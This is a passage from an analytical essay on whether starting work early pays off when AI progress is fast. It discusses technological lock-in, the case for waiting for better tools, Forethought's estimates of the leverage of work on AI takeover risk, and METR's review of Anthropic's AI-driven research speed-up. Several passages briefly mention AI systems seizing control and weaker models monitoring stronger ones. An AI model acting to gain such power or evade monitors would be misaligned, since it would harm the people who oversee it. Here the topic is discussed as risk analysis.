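For protective tools, though, the whole literature measures slightly the wrong thing, which is whether the pioneer keeps its profits or its customers. Netscape, an early web browser company, lost its lead to later rivals, but the people who used its browser in the meantime still had a browser. Similarly, a charity whose epidemic-warning system is replaced by a better one after four months has still supplied four months of warnings. The management findings count against the hope that a short head start will bring lasting influence, but they provide much less evidence about whether the head start was useful while it lasted.

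### When an early lead locks in

Economists have a theory of when early leads do last, and its most famous example is the typewriter. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, traced the QWERTY keyboard to Christopher Sholes, who rearranged the keys of his machine to stop its typebars from jamming. At the start of the 1880s the United States had not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines, and rival designs soon eliminated the jamming problem. Touch typing appeared late in that decade, and its inventors adapted it to QWERTY from the start. Typists learned QWERTY because offices had the machines, which gave offices more reason to buy them. By the mid-1890s the industry was converging on QWERTY.

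David attributes this to three conditions. The parts of the system had to fit each other, in this case the keyboard and the typist's memory of it. The system became cheaper for each user as more people adopted it. The investment was hard to reverse, since retraining a typist cost far more than altering a machine. David argues that under such conditions, chance events near the beginning have the greatest influence on the outcome, and even a small lead may be enough to decide it.

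Arthur (1989) modeled the idea in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*. Puffert's *Path Dependence* gives a simple version in which two technologies, A and B, compete for users who arrive one by one. Half of the users might prefer A by two points and the other half B by two points, and every ten previous adoptions make a technology worth one point more. Once A is more than 20 adoptions ahead, even the people who prefer B do better with A, and everyone chooses A from then on.

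In another version the worse technology wins. A is worth 10 points to its first user and gains one point with every ten adoptions, while B starts at 4 points and gains three with every ten. Each new user compares the current payoffs and picks A. After 90 adoptions A is worth 19 points, but B would have been worth 31 after the same number.

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed both the example and the model. In *The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990), they found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior to its best-known rival, the Dvorak layout. David had cited US Navy experiments in which faster typing on Dvorak repaid the cost of retraining within ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis considered those experiments dubious and cited ergonomic studies that put Dvorak's advantage at 2 to 6 percent at most.

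They objected to the model in a 1995 paper on the grounds that people can see ahead. If B will eventually be better, its owner can sell it below cost at first and recover the money later. In the example above, the owner would have to make up a shortfall of 6 points for the first customer, but the shortfall would disappear by about the twentieth. A laboratory study by Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan supports this objection. Hossain and Morgan looked for cases in which market participants stayed with an inferior product and found none, according to Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021).

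Puffert, who helped David with the original research, replies that foresight is often poor when a technology is new, so nobody knows which technology deserves the subsidy. He also points out that Liebowitz and Margolis never addressed David's explanation that QWERTY won because independent schools and manuals taught touch typing on it. Liebowitz and Margolis suggested that manufacturers could have trained typists on other layouts, but did not show that any had.

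QWERTY is thus a poor example of a market choosing badly, but still a fairly good example of an early lead that lasted. The criticism is also weaker for protective technology, because it assumes that someone can profit from promoting the better option. If two standards for AI agents work equally well for their buyers, but one makes it easier for outsiders to trace an agent's actions, most of the benefit of that traceability goes to people who are not customers. A supplier who offered an early discount to promote the traceable standard could not recover the cost from them, so whichever standard gets ahead first may well stay ahead.

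Lock-in therefore helps an early tool while fast technological change helps its later rivals, and which effect is stronger depends on two rates. As an invented example, suppose every ten users still add one point to a tool's value, an early tool gains 20 users a month, and the quality a newcomer can offer rises by half a point a month. The early tool itself does not improve. The table shows what happens when a rival arrives three months later.

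| | Rival's lead in quality | Early tool's lead from its users | New users choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pace | 1.5 points | 6 points | the early tool |
| Technology 13 times faster, adoption unchanged | 19.5 points | 6 points | the rival |
| Technology and adoption both 13 times faster | 19.5 points | 78 points | the early tool |

The early tool in the middle row would lose even with a longer head start, because each extra month adds more to the rival's quality than to the early tool's user base. If people keep adopting tools at the current rate while the technology improves much faster, early products should be displaced more easily than they used to be, though lock-in persists if adoption speeds up to match.

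A head start also survives if what people have adopted can be separated from the technology that keeps improving. The QWERTY layout outlived the typebars it was meant to keep apart. Puffert notes that the standard railway gauge comes from horse-drawn coal carts in the north of England, and trains now run on it at 300 kilometres an hour. Railways replaced every piece of the original equipment, but never all of it at once, so each new piece had to fit the old. A few weeks' head start is probably worth more to someone setting a file format, a reporting rule or a legal standard for AI than to someone selling a product built on this month's model.

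### The argument for waiting

The sceptic can go further and argue that starting early is sometimes worse than starting late. *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, a December 1999 paper by Gottbrath, Bailin and three other astronomers at the University of Arizona, considers a researcher with a very long calculation to run and enough money for one computer. Because the computing power available at a given price was then doubling every 18 months, the researcher could finish sooner by waiting some months and buying a faster machine than by starting at once on a slower one.

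If a task would take N months with today's tools, and the speed of the tools doubles every h months, someone who waits s months finishes after

finishing time = s + N × 2^(−s/h)

Take a task that needs 12 months of work with today's tools, and suppose that tools double in speed every four months.

| Start | Speed of tools | Time the work takes | Finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 1 | 12 months | month 12 |
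| After 2 months | 1.4 | 8.5 months | month 10.5 |
| After 4 months | 2 | 6 months | month 10 |
| After 8 months | 4 | 3 months | month 11 |
| After 12 months | 8 | 1.5 months | month 13.5 |

The team that waits four months finishes two months ahead of the team that starts immediately. Waiting a full year is a mistake, because by then there is little work left to save.

Waiting to start a task gets it finished sooner only if the task is long. If a task would take N months at today's speed, and speed doubles every h months, the first month of delay saves about N × 0.69 ÷ h months of work. This exceeds the month lost only if N is greater than about 1.44 times the doubling time. With doubling every four months, the threshold is 5.8 months. With the 18-month doubling time of 1999, it was 26 months, and Gottbrath and colleagues concluded that researchers should start anything shorter immediately.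 For a calculation that would have taken 41.2 months, the best plan was to take a year off and then finish in 26 months, about three months ahead of a colleague who had worked the whole time.

Faster progress lowers the threshold above which a task gets done sooner if the team waits for better tools. If tools that used to double in speed every 18 months improve 13 times as fast, the threshold falls from 26 months to two. A team with a 12-month task should then wait about three and a half months, and will finish in about five and a half months in total. At the old pace, it should have started at once. This counts against the view that fast progress makes it urgent to start early.

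The same problem arises in space travel on a larger scale. In a 1944 story by A. E. van Vogt, travellers spend 500 years on the way to Alpha Centauri and find that people who left later have already settled there. Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, called this an incentive trap, since a civilisation may keep putting off its departure for as long as it expects faster ships. But Kennedy also showed that the trap can be escaped, because travellers who leave at one best time arrive before those who leave at any other. If speeds grow 1.4 percent a year, the shortest combined wait and journey to Barnard's Star, about six light-years away, would take 712 years from 2006.

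Heller (2017), in *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel*, found much faster growth, with top speeds doubling every 15 years from the first steam locomotive to the Voyager 1 probe. At that rate, a crew facing a 100-year trip should wait 33 years and would arrive 55 years from now. Once a trip takes less than about 22 years, there is no point in waiting.

The argument already applies to AI development. In *The Longest Training Run*, Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) asked when a developer should start training a model that has to be ready by a fixed date. Starting earlier gives the run more time but worse chips and methods. If chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate g, the best length for the run is 1/g, however distant the date. Using more recent growth rates, Epoch AI puts the maximum length at about nine months, because a longer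 run would do worse than one that started later. If methods improved 13 times as fast while chips kept improving at their current rate, the formula would give about 25 days.

### When waiting fails

All these calculations assume that whoever starts now must keep using today's tools. That is true of a starship, and it was true of an astronomer who had spent the whole budget on one computer, but a team that works with AI models can often switch to a better model on the day it comes out. In the 12-month example, a team that starts at once and upgrades continuously finishes after about six and a half months, well ahead of the team that waits until month four. Sevilla and colleagues found a similar effect in training runs. When budgets, chips and methods all improve, the best run lasts 6.5 months if the developer cannot add new chips during the run and 10.2 months if it can.

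The argument for waiting therefore applies mostly to money, because a funder can save a grant and buy more research with it next year, while a researcher who waits four months cannot use those months later.

Waiting also fails when much of the work is a kind of learning that better tools do not speed up. Suppose seven of the twelve months go to trying out prototypes with hospital staff and finding out what they need. Better tools shorten only the other five months, which is below the 5.8-month threshold. A team that waits four months would then finish in month 13.5 instead of month 12. This further supports Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt's advice to invest in work that AI will be slow to automate, since nobody gains by putting such work off.

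Deadlines also matter, though a distant one is no reason to start early. In the original example, the team that starts at once is ahead until month 8, when the team that waited four months catches up. If people need the result before then, even in an incomplete form, the early team can give them more. The case for starting early is stronger still when nobody knows when a danger will arrive, because after three months the early team has built a quarter of its tool and the other team hasn't started.

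The expected improvement may also fail to come. A team that waits four months to start a 12-month task finishes sooner only if its tools are by then more than one and a half times as fast. Simons Foundation's *A Reckoning for Moore's Law* (2020) says easy computing gains began to end at the turn of the millennium, weeks after the Arizona astronomers wrote their paper. Kennedy warned that a change in growth rates can make it better to leave earlier. The closing paragraph of Kennedy's paper, quoted on the website Centauri Dreams, adds that it would be wrong to delay in the hope of a breakthrough that the known growth rate does not already include.

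Finally, waiting works only if other people improve the tools in the meantime. The astronomers could go to the beach because chip makers had plenty of other customers. If those customers had all waited too, the chip makers would have had no income to pay for the next generation of chips. General-purpose AI models will keep improving whether or not a small charity starts work on epidemic warnings this year, so the charity can leave that part to others. But if every such charity waits for better models, nobody will negotiate access to the hospital records or collect them, and the charities will have no data to use with the better models.

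## The case that speed leaves people less able to choose well

Fast AI progress may raise the stakes of decisions and also make people worse at making them. Someone can agree that a few weeks matter a great deal when progress is fast and still doubt that people will use those weeks well, because how much a decision matters is separate from how much anyone can do to improve it.

Suppose a government has to choose between two safety standards for AI and has a 50 percent chance of picking the better one by guessing. A year of study raises that chance to 80 percent, while four weeks of study raise it only to 55 percent. On average, the year of study gains 30 percent of the difference in value between the two standards, and the four weeks gain 5 percent. If AI progress speeds up by a factor of 13 and leaves the government only four weeks, the choice has to matter six times as much as before for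 the study to do as much good.

### Leverage and its two parts

MacAskill and Mia Taylor treat the two questions separately in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note about when to spend money and effort on making advanced AI go well. They think planners should ask how probable a scenario is and how much good their work would do if it came about. They call the second quantity leverage, and it is the only one they estimate. It has two parts:

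takeover impact = reduction in the risk of AI takeover × value of the future without a takeover

trajectory impact = increase in the value of a future without a takeover × chance of avoiding a takeover

In an AI takeover, AI systems seize control from humanity. Suppose a project lowers the risk of takeover by 2 percentage points, and a future without takeover would be worth a fifth of the best possible future. The project then gains 0.02 × 0.2, or 0.4 percent of the value of the best possible future. Another project might raise the value of a future without takeover by only 1 percentage point, but if the chance of avoiding takeover is 70 percent, it gains 0.7 percent.

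Because the terms are multiplied, the value of each kind of work depends on success at the other. Preventing an AI takeover is worth less if a dictator then rules the world, and a better constitution does little good if AI systems have already seized control.

### Why an early arrival probably means a faster one

MacAskill and Taylor compare three dates by which AI might do all AI research and development: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. In the 2027 scenario, one of today's leading American companies very likely reaches that point first, most governments have barely adopted AI, and no binding international agreements cover AI. By 2035, people have had years to get used to AI, but a Chinese company might lead. By 2045, the United States and China are about equally likely to lead.

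They expect progress after full automation to be fastest in the 2027 scenario, for two reasons. First, the software feedback loop is the fastest of the three and probably the first that AI can run without people, so an early explosion would come mostly from software. Second, if each improvement in AI is hard to achieve, AI takes longer to reach full automation and improves more slowly afterwards.

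Faster progress makes good decisions harder. Institutions get less warning of each problem and less time to use capable AI systems on it while people still control those systems. Many safety methods use a trusted, weaker model to watch or train a stronger one, and they work less well if the stronger model is far ahead. MacAskill and Taylor do see one advantage in an early date, because today's models learn from human writing and so may be unusually easy to align.

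But the comparison can't isolate the effect of speed. The world of 2035 differs from that of 2027 in its politics, chip supply and experience with AI, and any of these could make decisions better or worse at a given pace.

### What the estimates depend on

To estimate how good the future would be without a takeover, MacAskill and Taylor each guessed four probabilities and multiplied them. Each probability is conditional on everything in the rows above it having gone well.

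| | Taylor: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people do not end up controlling nearly everything | 76 / 80 / 75% | 80.1 / 86.5 / 80.1% |
| No other global catastrophe | 97 / 96 / 95% | 98.5 / 97 / 95.5% |
| Enough people with good values hold power | 57 / 65 / 55% | 16 / 19.5 / 13.7% |
| No major failure to reflect on values or bargain over them | 50 / 55 / 40% | 34.5 / 41.6 / 40.1% |
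| Value of the future, as published | 0.21 / 0.27 / 0.14 | 0.044 / 0.068 / 0.043 |

The future is worth about 30 percent more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one on Taylor's figures, and about 50 percent more on MacAskill's. Someone who could cut takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would therefore have to cut it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario to do as much good. (Taylor's probabilities for 2045 actually multiply to 0.16, not 0.14, but this does not change the order of the scenarios.)

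MacAskill is far more pessimistic than Taylor about every date, but their ratios are similar, and the choice between scenarios depends only on the ratios. These ratios are poorly supported. The lower risk of rule by a tiny group makes 2035 better than 2027 by only 5 percent on Taylor's figures and 8 percent on MacAskill's. Better values among those in power add 14 and 22 percent, and fewer failures of reflection add 10 and 21 percent. Taylor describes the numbers for these last two factors as guesses, and MacAskill is especially unsure about reflection. But one of Taylor's reasons for these numbers is that people are particularly likely to lock in hastily chosen values when AI arrives early.

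MacAskill and Taylor warn that they might easily have ranked the early scenario highest if they had made their estimates on another day. They first expected it to be better if AI arrived later, but changed their minds partly because they had underestimated how much more likely China is to dominate if AI arrives late. They put more weight on the general lesson that people who work on takeover risk should also ask how good the future would be if they succeed.

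### Which work suits which date

MacAskill and Taylor conclude that work to prevent takeover probably has the most leverage if full automation is two to ten years away. They think researchers and policymakers who already know the field should focus on the near end of that range, and funders on the far end. Work to improve the future in other ways, such as by preventing coups, probably has the most leverage if automation is more than ten years away.

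Funders are in a different position from researchers because money is hard to spend quickly. In the 2027 scenario, there isn't time to train many new researchers, so funders would have few good uses for tens of billions of dollars. With more time, the resources can also grow. MacAskill and Taylor put the past growth of the effective altruism community, which supports much of this work, at 10 to 25 percent a year. Eight more years at those rates would multiply its resources by between two and six. Slower progress would also give funders a longer period in which they could pay for thousands of AI systems to do research, without having to recruit people.

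The main consideration for work on the quality of the future is survival. MacAskill and Taylor expect a takeover to be less likely in later scenarios, so an improvement to the future is more likely to matter. They do not know whether improvements would be easier to make then. People would understand the problem better, but the researchers who worry about it now would probably have less influence over whoever was building AI.

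### The case for preparing for early dates

Trevor Levin, writing in Multiplier, a newsletter from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, puts more weight on scenarios in which AI arrives early, drawing on arguments by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. In those scenarios, few people will have worked on AI's risks, so each person's contribution counts for more. People can also aim their work better, because they already know which companies, techniques and political leaders are likely to matter.

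Levin and Ord both want people to plan for a range of dates. In a forum thread about his essay on "broad timelines", Ord suggested telling the public that leading forecasters can't rule out transformative AI before 2030 and think it will probably arrive before 2040. But Ord wants a forecast mainly so that people know the date by which their work must have had its effect. Levin replaces this deadline with important decisions spread over time, some of which will come well after AI passes any particular threshold.

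Levin's example is someone deciding whether to spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree that would make each later year of work 40 percent more effective, until the benefit runs out after 2036. He uses Greenblatt's rough guess that 15 percent of the importance of all AI decisions falls before 2029, 25 percent in 2029–2032, 20 percent in 2033–2036 and 40 percent later. Without the degree, the person's work through 2036 covers 60 percent of the total importance. With it, the person misses the first 15 percent but gets 1.4 times as much from the next 45 percent, which is equivalent to 63 percent and makes the degree slightly better.

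Levin then assumes that the same work does three times as much good in scenarios before 2029 as in those of 2029–2036, and a third as much in those after 2036. This raises the share before 2029 from 15 to 44 percent, and the degree comes out worse, at about 60 to 87. He admits that the multipliers may be totally wrong, since he adapted them from a 2024 staff survey that asked a somewhat different question. But his conclusion doesn't depend on the exact multipliers, because the degree comes out worse whenever early work is more than 1.2 times as valuable as later work.

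A threefold advantage would also be well above the threshold of 1.3 to 1.5 that MacAskill and Taylor set. They agree with Levin about people who can start work on takeover risk today, so the remaining dispute is mostly about funders and about work on the quality of the future.

Work that prepares for AI arriving early may keep some of its value even if AI arrives late. MacAskill and Taylor accept that a research community built for an early scenario could move on to other problems. Levin notes that researchers preparing for a distant scenario, by contrast, have to guess what AI and the people building it will be like. But it can also be a mistake to delay work that takes years to produce results, such as outreach to students or holding a junior political office, because someone who waits to see whether AI arrives early loses that time.

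None of this shows that faster progress gives people more leverage. Neglect is a reason to prepare for an early date, whether progress is then fast or slow. That reason would not apply to a fast explosion in 2040, because many people might be working on the problem by then.

### What AI advisers could speed up

The case against fast decisions may be overstated, because decision-makers will have AI to help them. If AI systems can do a year of research in four weeks, perhaps they can also do a year of policy analysis in that time. For this reason, *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) proposes AI tools that would strengthen human reasoning and strategic planning.

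The steps that still take human time limit how much AI advisers can help. Suppose a government normally needs twelve months to make a safety rule, with eight for analysis and drafting and four for public consultation and a vote. If AI progress becomes 13 times as fast, and AI advisers speed up the analysis and drafting by the same factor, the rule still takes about 4.6 months. By the time of the vote, AI has advanced by what used to be five years' progress instead of one. To hold that to one year's progress, the government would have to fit the consultation and the vote into nine days.

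Checking the advice also takes time. Cotra said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that if people check everything AI systems do, they slow the work down, but if they don't, they may give the systems enough power to take over. A decision process that kept pace with AI would therefore have to delegate to AI systems not only the research but also much of the checking and weighing of options.

Leaving some decisions to AI may be fine. According to Chicago Booth Review's *Do We Trust A.I. to Make the Right Decisions*, the researcher Berkeley Dietvorst advises organisations to consider how much moral weight a choice carries. He would consider giving a person the final say over which patients to treat first, because that choice carries much more than finding a route to a destination. This safeguard works only if the person has time to disagree, and an official who must approve a hundred recommendations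 an hour does not.

AI advice also has limits that more computing power may not remove. In Lawfare's *Cass Sunstein on What AI Can and Cannot Do*, the legal scholar says AI can remove much of the bias and inconsistency from human judgement but cannot predict revolutions. A government in the middle of an intelligence explosion might need to predict that kind of event.

### Consent, elections and trust

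Some decisions count only because particular people made them. An AI system might correctly predict in seconds how every citizen would vote on a treaty, but that would not mean any citizen had agreed to it.

Whether people should hand over such decisions anyway became a public dispute in November 2026, after *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported a clash among AI company leaders. Amodei denied that he favoured a handover. He wrote that no gain in efficiency or security could justify giving up legitimacy or self-determination, according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026).

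The philosophy blogger Matthew Adelstein had defended handing decisions to AI two months earlier, in Forethought's *Should We Hand Off the Most Important Decisions to AI*. He thinks this is the most likely route to a great future, because people might otherwise lock in today's values, which he believes would be catastrophic. One form he discusses is elected AI representatives. But his argument for delegating is that AI might reason better about ethics, which would apply at any speed of AI progress. Speed by itself is a poor reason to delegate, because a hasty decision to hand over power may be the hardest of all to reverse.

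Elections would remain slow even with better advice. If AI progress is 13 times as fast, a four-year term covers 52 years of progress at the old pace. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that replacing a leader can take months or years, so whoever holds power when superintelligence arrives may have won it well before. Voters therefore have to judge, before an intelligence explosion starts, how candidates would handle it.

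People also need time to learn whether they can trust an AI system. If it forecasts events a year ahead, they have to wait a year to check its forecasts on new questions, however quickly it produces them. Its developers can test it on past events, but an official who distrusts the system may distrust the test. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that politicians often choose advisers for loyalty and shared ideology, and may ignore good advice that they dislike. Some evidence suggests that people will listen to AI. In an experiment that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe, short conversations with GPT-4 lowered people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20 percent, and the effect lasted a couple of months. The same ability to persuade would also help someone who wanted to mislead voters.

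MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine AI negotiators that could considerably shorten bargaining over international agreements by exchanging secret information, finding a deal and then forgetting the secrets. But they doubt that superintelligence would dramatically speed up every new treaty or institution, since people still have to accept the result.

### What people can leave until later

If AI advisers will be so capable, people might do better to leave many questions to them. *Which questions can't we punt*, an essay Cotton-Barratt co-wrote, recommends this for much research on AI strategy. It argues that once AI makes the world's capacity for such research a hundred times greater, perhaps in about five years, today's work on distant problems will have added very little. It therefore advises researchers to concentrate on decisions that people must make before then.

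Ord replied that nobody can be sure the help will come in time. The explosion might happen inside a company that does not study the question, outsiders might lack access to the best systems, or AI might become good at engineering long before it is good at philosophy. A 50 percent chance that AI will make today's work on a topic redundant cuts the work's expected value to about half, and a 90 percent chance cuts it to about a tenth. Since one project is often more than twice as good as another, a 50 percent chance is not enough to rule a topic out.

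Cotton-Barratt answered that for some topics the chance could well exceed 90 percent. He compared them to space strategy, which people before the industrial revolution could have safely left to later generations. He also thought anyone who works on such a topic anyway should plan specifically for a world where the AI help doesn't arrive.

Ord's worries become more serious as progress speeds up, because a government may have only weeks to obtain a new AI adviser, learn to use it and act on its advice. MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in 2025 that American and British civil servants who handled sensitive matters could not easily use the strongest public models. They wanted governments to change the rules and train staff early.

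### Deciding before the rush

People can also give their consent in advance. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing on a trigger that marks the start of an intelligence explosion, such as AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers. A parliament could pass rules that take effect at that trigger, such as requiring companies to let inspectors test each new model. The consultation and the vote would still take the usual four months, but they would finish before the explosion began.

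Some agreements are possible only in advance. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed fifth of the power from superintelligence over a one-in-five chance at all of it, so both could gain by promising to share. Once one of them has all that power, it has little reason to make that promise.

A rule made in advance may fit badly when it takes effect, because the people who wrote it had to guess what the danger would look like. Someone also has to decide when the threshold for applying it has been reached. Researchers already disagree about how much AI speeds up their work, and a company close to the threshold would have a strong motive to report a smaller speedup.

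## How fast AI is improving now

Anthropic came close to a threshold of this kind in August 2026. Its safety policy sets the threshold at a doubling of overall progress that the company can plausibly attribute to AI. In its public risk report that month, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less confident private version of the report, which gave a central estimate of just under a twofold speedup. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the speedup might plausibly have passed twofold already.

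METR read the private version of Anthropic's Risk Report and calculated from one of the company's leading indicators that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. By early November, Anthropic was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" the doubling threshold. Cotra, who took no part in METR's investigation, thinks the company has already met it.

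### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the staff held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI usage. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of AI models, mostly for analysing the data.

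Some of the scores were for models that Anthropic had never released. METR could place these on the same timeline as the public models by using the date most Anthropic employees got access to each. It worked only from records and interviews, and did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. The estimate covers tasks with a clear goal and a result that someone can grade, and METR is unsure how far it applies to messier work.

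METR also guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, that means it would have risen by only about 20 percent without AI's help. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a large role when the acceleration began in late 2025, and that AI later became the main cause. Anthropic's researchers have no consensus on AI's share.

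For now, AI mostly speeds up people's research. It cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life". One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they try far more ideas with AI.

Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. METR kept control of its conclusions, so the redactions make the figure of 2 less certain but do not by themselves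 suggest that it is too high or too low.

Anthropic also withdrew partway through a planned METR check of how the company divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. The check would have provided rare outside evidence of which research a leading laboratory automates first.

### The index behind the estimate

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so the past year brought as much progress as nearly two years at the old pace.

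That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not METR's choices about how to build the index and which models to include. One such choice is how far apart to place the benchmark tasks on a scale of difficulty. A new model that solves a few more of the hardest tasks gains many points if those tasks are far apart on the scale, but few if they are close together. Under other assumptions of this sort, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The problem is likely to get worse, because Anthropic's models already solve most of the tasks in many of its benchmarks.

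When METR includes models from all developers, its estimate falls to 1.4. METR says the difference may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later improvement, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) lists the 1.4 estimate among the assessment's important limitations but still considers the central finding significant.

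The 1.4 figure may be more useful for the timing question. A hospital that wants a defensive tool before attackers get better models has to worry about every developer's models. At 1.4 times the old pace, those models improve as much during a month's delay as they used to in six weeks. Someone choosing when to pause work inside Anthropic should use the company's own pace, at which a month brings about as much progress as two months used to.

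### One jump or a faster trend

Much of the argument about Anthropic's index concerns one model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the company announced in April 2026. It scored about eight points higher than Claude Opus 4.6 had two months earlier. Anthropic published trend lines that bend at different models. The line that bends at Opus 4.5, from late 2025, becomes 1.86 times as steep, and the line that bends at Opus 4.6 becomes 4.28 times as steep. On the steeper line, Anthropic made more than eight months of progress at the earlier pace in two months, but that line depended almost entirely on Mythos Preview's score.

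Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, put the jump at six months of progress in two and considered four explanations:

- The result was a fluke, or Anthropic was catching up after lagging on the index.
- Anthropic had increased training compute by an unusual amount, which it could not keep repeating. Mythos cost users about five times as much as its predecessor, which suggests a model about five times as large.
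- AI was learning general skills for long tasks, so that progress on benchmarks of such tasks would keep accelerating.
- AI had made Anthropic's researchers so productive that they could make progress three times as fast.

Todd found the first two most plausible. He doubted the fourth because the numbers were too small. Anthropic's staff said that Mythos made them four times as productive, but Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimated about 1.6 times. Todd thought that would make overall progress only 1.2 times as fast. Even with a fourfold gain in productivity, Anthropic expected overall progress to be less than twice as fast.

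Later models have weakened the first two explanations. If the jump were a one-off, progress after it should be no faster than before it. Mowshowitz points out that the public models alone could still fit a single jump at Mythos, but that the unreleased models in METR's data rule this out. Including the unreleased models also raised the estimated factor from about 1.7 to 1.9. A large increase in training compute could explain part of the jump, but METR says compute has not been growing faster than before.

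AI progress may have both jumped once and then continued at a faster rate. dprkay redrew METR's chart with a one-off rise at Mythos and found that the line after it was still 1.63 times as steep as the line before. If the effects of using Mythos took ten weeks to show up, the factor was 1.69. On this reading, progress did speed up, but by less than the headline figure. dprkay suspects that the factor was about 1.5 for much of 2026 and reached 2 only recently.

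The evidence so far does not support the extreme reading of Mythos, at least. The index has been rising about 29 points a year by dprkay's estimate, almost exactly the rate of Anthropic's gentler line from April. Anyone who planned around the steeper line would have expected more than twice as much progress since April.

dprkay also mentions hiring. Two of the eleven researchers whom METR quotes brought it up, and one of them thought it was the biggest cause of the speed-up. But hiring explains an acceleration only if it has itself sped up. A company whose research staff grew by half every year, before and after October 2025, would have needed some other cause.

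### Whether the whole field has sped up

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous LessWrong commenter nostalgebraist offers an explanation that does not depend on help from AI researchers. The best scores on the public Epoch index began to rise about twice as fast in mid or late 2024, when developers introduced reasoning models. They train these models to work through a problem before answering, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks. When nostalgebraist looked at each developer separately, only OpenAI's models showed the change in 2024. Anthropic's scores kept rising at the same rate until late 2025, when that rate also roughly doubled.

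Each company may have doubled its pace once, for the same reason, about a year apart. In that case, the leading edge of the field would be moving about twice as fast as in 2023, rather than the four times you would get by multiplying the two doublings. Nobody attributed OpenAI's doubling to AI assistance, because AI agents in 2024 were not good enough to help much.

This explanation fits both METR's lower figure for all developers and Anthropic's slow stretch before late 2025, which METR says could inflate the ratio. In both accounts, causes other than AI mattered at the start. They differ over 2026, when METR thinks AI became the main cause. Readers can't see most of METR's evidence for that, so nostalgebraist's explanation remains a serious alternative.

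Todd calculates that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Most of this acceleration came from Anthropic making up a larger share of the total. OpenAI had been growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so combined growth would have sped up even if each company's growth rate had stayed the same.

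*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, 2026) tested for acceleration more formally, though before most of the models in METR's data existed. It fitted eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, to four measures of progress. It fitted each curve to the early data, checked how well that curve predicted the next six months, then added another data point and repeated the test. This guards against choosing a curve that matches the past well but predicts badly.

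The Epoch index, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics benchmarks had all clearly accelerated since 2023. (A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a given success rate, usually 50 or 80 percent.) Two straight lines fit the data best, one for reasoning models and one for other models, with reasoning models starting higher and improving two to three times as fast. But several accelerating curves fit nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a growth rate.

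A single straight line best fitted the fourth measure, which came from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Models get five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, conditions that developers have not been training them for. The data include only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so it would be easy to miss a change in pace. The three measures that did accelerate mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check an answer and reinforcement learning works well. Progress may have sped up much less in work such as negotiation or medicine.

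A different method, based on time horizons, gives a similar speed-up factor. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a post about METR's 2026 update, time horizons now grow about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. The ratio of the logarithms of these growth factors gives a speed-up of about 2.1. The post forecasts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of computing power and developers can no longer expand it so quickly.

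### How much faster researchers must be working

Cotra starts from a doubled overall pace at Anthropic and calculates the much larger labour uplift needed to produce it. The result depends heavily on where the true value falls in METR's range. The table uses the same growth rates as before, 0.65 orders of magnitude a year from training compute and 0.95 from better methods. It assumes that AI causes the whole speed-up and that labour and experiment compute matter equally.

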